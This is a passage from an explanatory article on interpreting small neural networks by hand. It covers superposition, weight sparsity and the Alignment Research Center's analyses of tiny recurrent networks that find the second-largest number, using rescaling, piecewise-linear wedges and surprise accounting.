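# Interpreting small neural networks by hand, and whether sparse connections make neurons easier to interpret

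## What does it mean to interpret a neural network by hand?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, connected by numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result as a web of connections too dense for a person to understand easily.

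Interpreting a neural network by hand means that a person looks at the trained network's weights and at what each neuron does on various inputs, then writes a short description of each neuron's job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s went through text-processing networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The same survey calls manual inspection impractical at the size of current models. One possible response is to build networks that are easier to read, and an obvious way to try this is to remove most of the connections.

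### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. The most common nonlinearity in this literature is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

In one small network, neuron A has two inputs with weights 1 and −1, and a bias of 0. On the inputs 5 and 3, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. On the inputs 3 and 5, the sum is −2, and ReLU turns it into 0. So neuron A computes how much the first number exceeds the second. Neuron B has weights −1 and 1, so it computes how much the second exceeds the first. An output unit adds A and B with a weight of 1 each. The whole network therefore computes the distance between the two numbers, and each of its six weights has an explanation.

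Neurons that work side by side, like A and B, form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input, so it can change from one input to the next even though the weights stay fixed after training. In a dense network, every neuron has a nonzero weight to nearly every neuron in the next layer, so the number of connections grows much faster than the number of neurons.

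Training starts from random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number (the loss), shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This process doesn't favour round numbers or neurons with roles we can name. A network trained to compute distances might give neuron A the weights 0.5 and −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, which produces the same result, or it might split A's computation among ten neurons, none of which has a describable function on its own.

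### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. Each entry in the list is a channel. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial values plus everything that components have added since. An attention head carries information between tokens. It uses the stream to compute three short lists for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, entry by entry, and sums the products into a score. It then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one and adds the average of the values, weighted by those shares, to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on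 one token at a time and contains ordinary neurons like A and B, with weights that read from channels and weights that write to them. LayerNorm rescales the values a component reads from the stream. For any one input, this is little more than multiplying by a single factor, as Barez and colleagues explain, but the factor depends on the whole stream, so changing one channel slightly alters the reading of all the others.

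ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, but no nonlinearity acts on individual residual channels, and this difference matters for naming them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that without such a nonlinearity, one can mix the channels with an invertible transformation, undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but whose channels mean something else. ReLU rules this out for neurons. They therefore reserve the word "neuron" for units with a nonlinearity like ReLU, and hold that only for these units does it make sense to ask whether a single one is interpretable. Requiring most weights to be exactly zero has a similar effect on channels, because mixing them would fill in the zeros.

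### What counts as evidence for a neuron's role

Naming a neuron's role means making a claim about what activates it and how it affects the rest of the network. Researchers have three main kinds of evidence for such a claim: the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the inputs that activate it, and what happens when they remove it.

The weights are enough to interpret neuron A, and they can still reveal a lot in a real network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that seemed to detect curves at particular angles. One such neuron takes input from a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The weights from cruder detectors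 for the opposite orientation are negative. The curve neurons in turn feed detectors of circles and spirals. One can more or less read the algorithm off the weights, though Olah and colleagues concede that they do not understand the role of many smaller ones. Also, a weight from an earlier unit is informative only if you already know what that unit stands for.

Looking at inputs is easier. You run a large dataset through the network and collect the examples on which the neuron fires most strongly. For the curve neurons, these were pictures of curves. Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it activates the neuron. *Toward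 Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes that the dataset method can reveal only what the dataset contains. The strongest examples can also mislead, because a neuron may fire strongly for curves and moderately for something else that never makes the top of the list. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article on the same neurons, therefore treats a strong response to curves as the easy part. It is harder to show that the neuron responds to curves and not to something that merely accompanies them, that it does so across sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no other meaningful function.

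Ablation tests the other end, the neuron's effect on the output. If a neuron in an image classifier really detects dogs, and is the only one that does, then disabling it should make the classifier worse at dogs; that is the example Räuker and colleagues use, and they value the method because it shows causes where dataset examples show correlations. There is more than one way to disable a neuron, though. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0. Mean ablation freezes it at its average over some body of data. Suppose the inputs to the distance network are random numbers between 0 and 10. Neuron A then averages about 1.67, and the two methods give rather different impressions of it:

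| Inputs | Correct output | A set to zero | A set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.67 |

Zero ablation is easier to interpret here because A outputs zero when it detects nothing. If a neuron's output normally stays around 8, zero would be an unusual value, and the damage might reflect that more than the neuron's function. Räuker and colleagues also warn that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed at the same time. A neuron can look useless under ablation if another part of the network can do the same job.

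None of this evidence is conclusive alone, and researchers rarely collect all of it. Of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues give for their curve detectors, four concern inputs, two concern weights, and the last is a reconstruction with hand-set weights. None is an ablation. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron for the word "blue" by its inputs and by intervention. It fires on "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down shifts the model's output toward or away from blue things.

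### Circuits, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron does little by itself, so researchers also study circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that together carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. Circuits are described at very different levels of detail. For Barez and colleagues, a node may be as coarse as a whole attention or MLP block. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a node as a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge as one nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one, therefore has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient (the behaviour survives when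 they ablate everything else) and whether it is necessary (the behaviour fails when they ablate the circuit).

Circuits are hard to trace mainly because many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check that it was not detecting something subtle that these have in common, and the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and you can't tell from its value which of them matter.

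The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

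For example, two units can store three concepts if each concept is assigned a pattern of activations: (1, 0) for the first, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. We read a concept back by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adding the products and applying ReLU. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. All three concepts can be read back correctly this way as long as only one is present at a time. If the first and second are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, an error that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Both units are polysemantic, since each takes nonzero values for at least two of the concepts.

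Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained toy networks on synthetic data to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When concepts were rare, it stored extra ones, which caused some interference. For large language models, however, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Superposition is therefore one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. It is relevant to sparsity because spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections.

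### Sparse weights and sparse activations

"Sparse" has several uses in this field, and they are easy to mix up. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero, in other words the share of possible connections that do not exist. Activation sparsity is the share of units that are silent on a given input. The distance network has no weight sparsity at all, since its six weights are all nonzero, yet whenever its two inputs differ exactly one of A and B is silent, so half of its hidden layer is inactive. The two properties can also occur together. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the training also holds activations to about 1 nonzero in 4. (Elhage and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for concepts that seldom occur in the data.)

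Mixture-of-experts models are often confused with weight-sparse models because they send each token through only a few of their many alternative blocks, called experts, leaving much of the network idle. But almost all the weights inside the experts are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as weight-dense. Results about weight sparsity therefore do not automatically apply to them.

A network can become weight-sparse by pruning, which removes weights or units after training, or by training under a rule that keeps most weights at zero.

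### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Testing whether sparse networks are more interpretable requires a measure of interpretability, and researchers have used several that are not equivalent.

In the most familiar sense, a neuron is interpretable if it responds to one concept. Network dissection measures this for image networks. People label the regions of many images that show a given thing, and a program computes how well the regions where the neuron fires match the labelled ones by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. Räuker and colleagues cite a study that applied dissection to pruned networks.

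Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting connections, or edges, and treat fewer edges as more interpretable. They wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they cut the model down to the smallest circuit that still performs it well. Their main score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in these circuits. They acknowledge that this does not fully capture what people ordinarily mean by "interpretable", and they also describe a few circuits that they worked through by hand.

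Interpreting a network by hand can also mean explaining a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for nonzero weights that each have their own explanation. This differs from finding a small circuit, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

The most demanding standard for understanding a group of neurons is reconstruction, which means setting the weights yourself and getting the same behaviour. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1. They worked out the algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it in a network whose weights they set by hand.

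Neuron A in the distance network passes all four tests, which is why tiny networks are pleasant to work with. In larger networks, some tests can pass while others fail. A circuit of a dozen edges may run through neurons that each do five other things on other inputs, and a neuron with one clear meaning may have thousands of incoming weights that nobody can explain. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about sparsity and both be right, if one counts edges and the other scores neurons.

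## How do you work out what each neuron in a tiny network does?

The distance network is easy to read because a person picked its weights. A good trained network to practise on comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published in January 2026. The network has 10 weights and no biases. It takes two numbers, one after the other, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one. Other networks in the collection do the same task on longer sequences. ARC tests the network on numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are negative. The network picks the wrong position about once in 13,000 pairs. A good explanation should account for both the successes and the rare failures from the weights alone.

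### A recurrent network with two neurons

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Its neurons' activations at each step, called the hidden state, depend on the current item and the previous hidden state. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) treats such a network as an ordinary layered network with one layer for each step and the same weights in every layer.

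This network has two neurons. Write x₀ and x₁ for the two numbers, h for the hidden state, I for the two input weights, R for the four recurrent weights (from each neuron to itself and to the other), and O for the four output weights. Three equations then define the whole network:

- h₀ = (0, 0)
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(R·hₜ + I·xₜ), for t = 0 and then t = 1
- outputs = O·h₂

The state starts at zero, changes once for each number, and then produces two scores, one per position. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

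### Removing the arbitrary scales

If you multiply the input to a ReLU by any positive number, its output is multiplied by the same number. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) calls this property positive homogeneity. You can therefore multiply all the weights coming into a neuron by a positive number, divide all the weights going out of it by the same number, and get a network that computes the same function.

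A recurrent weight from one neuron to another is outgoing for the first and incoming for the second, so rescaling either neuron affects it. To rescale the whole network, each neuron gets its own positive factor, which multiplies its input weight and divides its output weights. The weight from neuron k to neuron j is multiplied by j's factor and divided by k's. A neuron's weight to itself doesn't change, because the two operations cancel. Neyshabur and colleagues work out this rule and prove that these are the only neuron-by-neuron rescalings that preserve the weight sharing.

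ARC uses this freedom to turn each input weight into +1 or −1. The signs survive because the factors are positive. Call the neuron with the positive input weight P (plus) and the other one M (minus). Here is an example with invented weights, where P gets a factor of 2 and M a factor of 0.5:

| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input to P | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input to M | −2 | −1 |
| P to itself | −0.8 | −0.8 |
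| M to P | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| P to M | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| M to itself | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| P to the first and second output | 2 and −2 | 1 and −1 |
| M to the first and second output | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 |

On the inputs 10 and 9, both versions output −2 and 2. Before the rescaling, the connection from P to M looks about fourteen times as strong as the one from M to P. Afterwards the two are nearly equal, so the apparent difference came only from the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activation. Input weights of ±1 are a convention, and others would also work. For instance, *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* scales each neuron so that its incoming weights and bias have a combined size of one.

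### Reading the signs and sizes

After rescaling the trained network, ARC found a simple pattern. Each neuron has a negative weight to itself, of size 1 or less. Each has a positive weight to the other neuron, of size 1 or more. P has a positive weight to the first output and a negative one to the second, and M has the reverse. (In networks that take images, people often draw a neuron's input weights as a picture, but here there is only one per neuron.) If a, b, c and d stand for the sizes of the recurrent weights, one step of the network looks like this:

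- new P = ReLU(x − a·P + b·M)
- new M = ReLU(−x + c·P − d·M)

where a and d are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1.

The state starts at zero, so after the first number, P holds x₀ if it is positive, and M holds its absolute value if it is negative. At the second step, P's sum includes x₀ with its sign reversed, so you can guess that P ends up with roughly x₁ − x₀ and M with roughly x₀ − x₁. The accuracy depends on a, b, c and d.

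### Deriving the formula

Subtracting the first output from the second gives v·M − u·P, where u and v are positive numbers that come from the output weights. If the difference is positive, the network picks the second position, which is right when x₁ is the smaller number.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step P is x₀ and M is 0. After the second step P is ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀) and M is ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁). So P is on when x₁ exceeds a·x₀, and M is on when x₁ is below c·x₀. Since a is at most 1 and c at least 1, these ranges can overlap. The same reasoning for a negative x₀ gives six cases in total:

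| First number | Second number | Neurons on | Second output minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below a·x₀ | M | v(c·x₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | both | (ua + vc)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| positive | above c·x₀ | P | u(a·x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | below b·x₀ | M | v(d·x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | both | (ub + vd)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| negative | above d·x₀ | P | u(b·x₀ − x₁) |

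A function like this is piecewise linear, meaning that within each case it is a fixed multiple of x₀ minus a fixed multiple of x₁. If you plot the pairs (x₀, x₁) on a plane, the cases are six wedges that meet at the origin, because without biases, doubling both inputs doubles every other value in the network.

In the four wedges where only one neuron is on, the signs and sizes guarantee the right answer. In the first row, for example, x₁ is below a·x₀ and therefore below x₀, and the formula is positive because c·x₀ is at least x₀. The other three wedges work the same way.

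When x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, the input falls in one of the two wedges where both neurons are on, and there the signs and sizes are not enough. For a positive x₀, the network switches its answer where x₁ equals x₀ times a weighted average of a and c. For a negative x₀, the average is of b and d. The correct switching point is x₁ = x₀, so both averages must be exactly 1. The invented weights above meet this condition, since 0.8 and 1.2 average to 1, as do 1.4 and 0.6. That network gets every pair right even though none of its recurrent weights is a round number. For the trained network, ARC had to check the actual coefficients of x₀ and x₁, and found that they agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

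So P signals roughly how far the second number exceeds the first, and M how far the first exceeds the second. In the invented network, though, P also fires on the inputs 10 and 9, where the second number is smaller, and both neurons are on for about one in ten pairs drawn from a bell curve. When both are on, the answer depends on which activation is larger after weighting by u and v.

### Checking the formula against the errors

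The small mismatch between the coefficients should cause mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. If the P-to-M weight in the invented network changes from 1.2 to 1.201, the average for positive numbers becomes 1.0005. On the inputs 1 and 1.0003, P then ends at 0.2003 and M at 0.2007, so the network picks the second position although the first number is smaller.

When both numbers come from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction from the origin of the plane is equally likely. The error rate is then the share of the full circle that lies between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where the network actually switches. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the switching line by 1/4,096 of a radian. This creates two thin wedges, one for positive pairs and one for negative pairs, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the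 rate ARC measured by running the network.

Predicting the error rate is a more demanding test than predicting high accuracy, because the network would still get more than 99% of pairs right even if both averages were 5% too high. ARC points out that estimating such a low error rate by trial would also take tens of thousands of random pairs, while the formula takes a handful of operations. ARC considers this network fully understood by its own measure, but it does not think that checking wedges one at a time would adequately explain a much deeper network, where the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth.

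### Building the network by hand

The analysis also suggests how to do better than training did. If a, b, c and d all equal 1, and all the output weights have the same size, both averages are exactly 1. ARC therefore proposes these weights:

- input weights: +1 to P, −1 to M
- recurrent weights: (−1, +1) into P and (+1, −1) into M, counting from P and then from M
- output weights: (+1, −1) into the first output and (−1, +1) into the second

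Try the inputs 3 and 1. At the first step P gets 3 and M gets −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the state is (3, 0). At the second step P gets −3 from its own old activation and +1 from the new number, which makes −2 and becomes 0. M gets +3 and −1, which makes 2. The state (0, 2) then gives the outputs −2 and 2, and the network picks the second position, where the 1 is. The table adds some other pairs, including negative ones:

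| Inputs | State after the first number | State after the second | Outputs | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | −2 and 2 | second |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and −2 | first |
| −2 and 4 | (0, 2) | (6, 0) | 6 and −6 | first |
| −2 and −5 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | −3 and 3 | second |
| −5 and −2 | (0, 5) | (3, 0) | 3 and −3 | first |

It works for every pair of different numbers. After the first step, P minus M equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative. The recurrent weights subtract this difference from P's sum and add it to M's, so P ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and M at ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the higher output is always the one for the smaller number. There are no longer any wedges where both neurons are on, and the names that were approximate for the trained network are now exact. P and M compute the same two functions as the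 neurons of the distance network, but here the network has to store one of the numbers first.

### Using the same steps on other networks

The same routine applies to other small ReLU networks, and each step protects against a different mistake. You rescale first because otherwise you may base your interpretation on meaningless differences in weight size.

The next step is to look for weights close to zero that you can ignore. Ignoring them leaves fewer connections to explain and sometimes separates off a group of neurons that you can study alone. ARC didn't need this step for a network with two neurons but relied on it for a larger one in the same collection. Before ignoring a small weight, you have to check how active the neuron it comes from is, because a weight of 0.01 from a neuron with an activation of 500 contributes 5. You can skip this check for a weight of exactly zero, because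 it stays zero however you rescale the network.

A formula can show you that a description of a neuron fits only the inputs you tried. After watching the hand-built network on pairs, you might say that P computes how far the latest number exceeds the one before it. With a third number, the equations give ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + x₀), so on 5, 1 and 2, P outputs 6, while the description gives 1. A good test of the formula is to predict something that you did not use to find it, preferably where and how often the network fails, because an explanation that covers only the successes may describe the task more than the network.

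Ablation can show that a neuron does more than its name suggests. Going by its name, M should matter only when the first number is larger. With M set to zero at both steps, the hand-built network still answers correctly on 1 and 3. On 3 and 1, both outputs are 0, so it gives no answer, as expected. But it also gives no answer on −5 and −2, even though the second number is larger, because M also stores negative numbers at the first step. With M set to zero only at the second step, the network gets −5 and −2 right again.

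Building a network by hand also catches this kind of omission. If you had overlooked M's storage role and set the weight from M to P to zero, the hand-built version would have failed on −5 and −2. A working hand-built network shows that the explanation is enough to do the task, but not that the trained network does the task that way. The invented network from the rescaling example also gets every pair right, with different weights and overlapping neurons.

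Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. Earlier work had found one algorithm for this task in a trained network. The 2023 study found that others were common too. Which of the two main algorithms a network learned depended on the relative strength of its attention and its linear layers. A hand-built version of either algorithm could be perfectly accurate and still wrongly describe a particular trained network.

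Even for a single trained network, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two yes-or-no inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit in it. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and on average each allowed about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Interventions did not single out one explanation either. When they changed the intermediate values in two candidate algorithms and made the corresponding changes in the network, both algorithms matched the network's outputs perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

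XOR has only four possible inputs, which probably makes it unusually easy to fit. The six-wedge formula leaves much less freedom because it comes from the trained weights and covers every pair of numbers. It also connects the hand-built network to the trained one neuron by neuron, since setting a, b, c and d to 1 and evening out the output weights turns one into the other. Such a close match is rarely possible. ARC has a highly accurate hand-built model for a larger network in its collection, but cannot match most of the trained neurons to it.

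## How large a network has been fully understood by hand?

ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network of 32 weights, but it has not managed this for one with 432 weights despite a lot of work. By a looser standard, researchers have understood a transformer with over 200,000 weights that adds numbers. The networks also perform different tasks, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand.

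### Four neurons and three numbers

The 32-weight network does the same task as the two-neuron network in the previous section, but on three numbers. It has four hidden neurons, with 4 input weights, 16 recurrent weights and 12 output weights, and it finds the second-largest number 98.5% of the time.

Listing wedges is already unwieldy for four neurons over three steps, which allow 4,096 on-off combinations, though many of these can't occur. Two neurons over two steps allow only 16, of which six occur. ARC therefore looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several cases. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the roles of P and M, so any result for a positive first number also holds for a negative one. In a trained network the symmetries are imperfect, and relying on each one reduces accuracy somewhat.

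ARC used these symmetries to derive two estimates of the network's accuracy from its weights, one requiring less computation than the other. They were roughly as efficient as measuring accuracy on random examples. The analysis also led to a better network with hand-set weights, which cuts the error rate from about one in 67 to one in 10,000. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the two-neuron one.

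### Five readable neurons out of sixteen

The next network takes ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons, with 16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 output weights. It is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so listing the wedges is infeasible even if only a tiny share of the combinations occur. ARC therefore rescaled the neurons and looked for ones that compute something a person can name.

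Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a nearly closed pair, with no strong connections from any other neuron. If N2 and N4 stand for their activations and x for the current number, the strong weights are all close to 1 or −1 and give:

- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

N2 and N4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. At each step, N2 is set to their previous sum, which is the old maximum, and N4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then the new maximum. On the inputs 1, 3 and 2, the pair (N2, N4) takes the values (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0).

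Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair:

- new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
- new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

N7 measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum. N6 compares the latest number with a maximum that leaves out the number just before it, because N6 gets input from N2, which lags one step behind, but not from N4. If it also got input from N4, it would be the same as N7.

Neuron 1 has four strong recurrent connections:

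- new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

This makes sense once you substitute what the other neurons hold. N2 + N4 is the old maximum, and N7 is the old maximum minus the previous number, so N2 + N4 − N7 is the previous number. N6 is the old maximum calculated without the number two places before the latest, minus the previous number. Adding N6 therefore leaves only that maximum, which N1 compares with the latest number.

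The table follows all five neurons on the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 0, using the rounded weights:

| Latest number | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row the latest number is 0, so N6, N7 and N1 are three maxima. N7 is the maximum of all the numbers, which is 3. N6 leaves out the 2 and is still 3. N1 leaves out the 3 and is 2, which shows that 3 was the largest number and 2 the second-largest.

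ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima, and they are clearly useful for the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes one for each of the ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But this network needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't be a rough copy of it.

All five named neurons have few strong connections. The formulas above use 11 of their 80 incoming recurrent weights. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC has no comparable formulas for them. This is weak evidence that sparse connections make neurons easier to interpret, because ARC found the five by looking for weights close to zero, a method that would miss a densely connected neuron with a simple role.

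The small weights are also not exactly zero, and the large ones are not exactly 1. If N2's weight to itself were 0.98 and the first number were 3, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% a step, to about 2.60 when the tenth number arrives. A final 2.7 would then register as a new maximum. ARC has not worked out the combined effect of these errors, which grow as one neuron's formula builds on another's.

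### What readers of ARC's post found

Some readers tried to interpret the 432-weight network and posted their results in the comments. One fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula described the neurons' behavior well, but the reader had not derived it from the weights and thought it was far from complete by ARC's standard.

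Keane, another reader, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network stopped making mistakes. The errors therefore come from the eight other inputs, which shouldn't affect the answer. He also found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduces accuracy, so the eleven unnamed neurons can't be ignored.

With only two nonzero inputs, the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable. Once you know which neurons are active at each step, ReLU acts linearly, so you can multiply the remaining weights together into a single linear formula for the rest of the sequence. Keane used this to compute the final state from the two values, their positions and the patterns. ARC had replied to his earlier results by asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. His formula doesn't provide that, because it covers only inputs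 on which the network makes no mistakes and can't account for the 4.7% of sequences the network gets wrong.

### Explanations as estimates of accuracy

ARC asks for a number because it defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy that you deduce from its structure. If you guess, before any analysis, that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, you have already made a mechanistic estimate, though a poor one.

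The definition rules out assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. A network takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. You then try a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator must estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, although most people would conclude that it is close to 1, because the estimator has established only those hundred outputs and has no basis for assuming that the rest match. It may answer 1 only when given a reason why they would.

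As a practical test, ARC compares such an estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on the 432-weight network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a moment. This typically gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to come as close with the same amount of computation. It would also have to do so on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since one estimate can be right by luck. ARC says it would regard this as a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in its collection.

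Sampling is much worse at measuring rare failures, which is why ARC wants an alternative. If a disaster needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, you would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see it happen. But if you know that the conditions are independent, you can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the estimates.

### Counting surprise in bits

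ARC has a stricter test for whether an understanding is complete, which it calls surprise accounting. The test adds how surprising the explanation's findings are to how surprising the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through an example of a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, that is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. Comparing all the gates shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true, and therefore so is the OR. Checking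 this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The bill for the two-neuron network comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 wedges with one neuron on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 wedges with both neurons on | 22 |

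The 4 bits in the middle look redundant, because the signs and sizes already determine which coefficient is larger in those wedges, by the formulas in the previous section. Without them, the total would be 36, which hardly changes the conclusion.

ARC compares the total with the amount of optimization that went into the network. If you would have to draw about a trillion random sets of weights to find one that performs this well, training did the equivalent of 40 bits of selection. When the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC thinks they plausibly match for the two-neuron network, but it did not measure the amount of optimization, which is a weakness in a test that otherwise looks very exact.

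By the same accounting, nobody can explain the 432-weight network by listing wedges. Its weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, and training can't have done more selection than that. An explanation that uses even one bit per wedge exceeds this limit once there are about 14,000 wedges.

### Progress since the challenge

ARC has since beaten sampling on a different kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of all possible inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than each neuron's average, the next adds how pairs of neurons vary together, and further versions add relations among three or more. On networks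 with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

This method suits the 432-weight network poorly for three reasons. First, the network is trained, which can make particular relations among many neurons important, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that a user would have to specify which ones the method tracks. Second, the network is only 16 neurons wide, and Wu and colleagues found that tracking more relations can make the estimate worse in narrow networks. Third, it is recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder because reusing the same weights at every step can create structure that would be very unlikely in an ordinary layered network.

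In late September 2026, ARC's list of posts included a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, but no follow-up on the 432-weight network. A researcher at ARC, writing on his own behalf, says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure that training puts into a network and using it to improve an estimate.

### Why other researchers accept less

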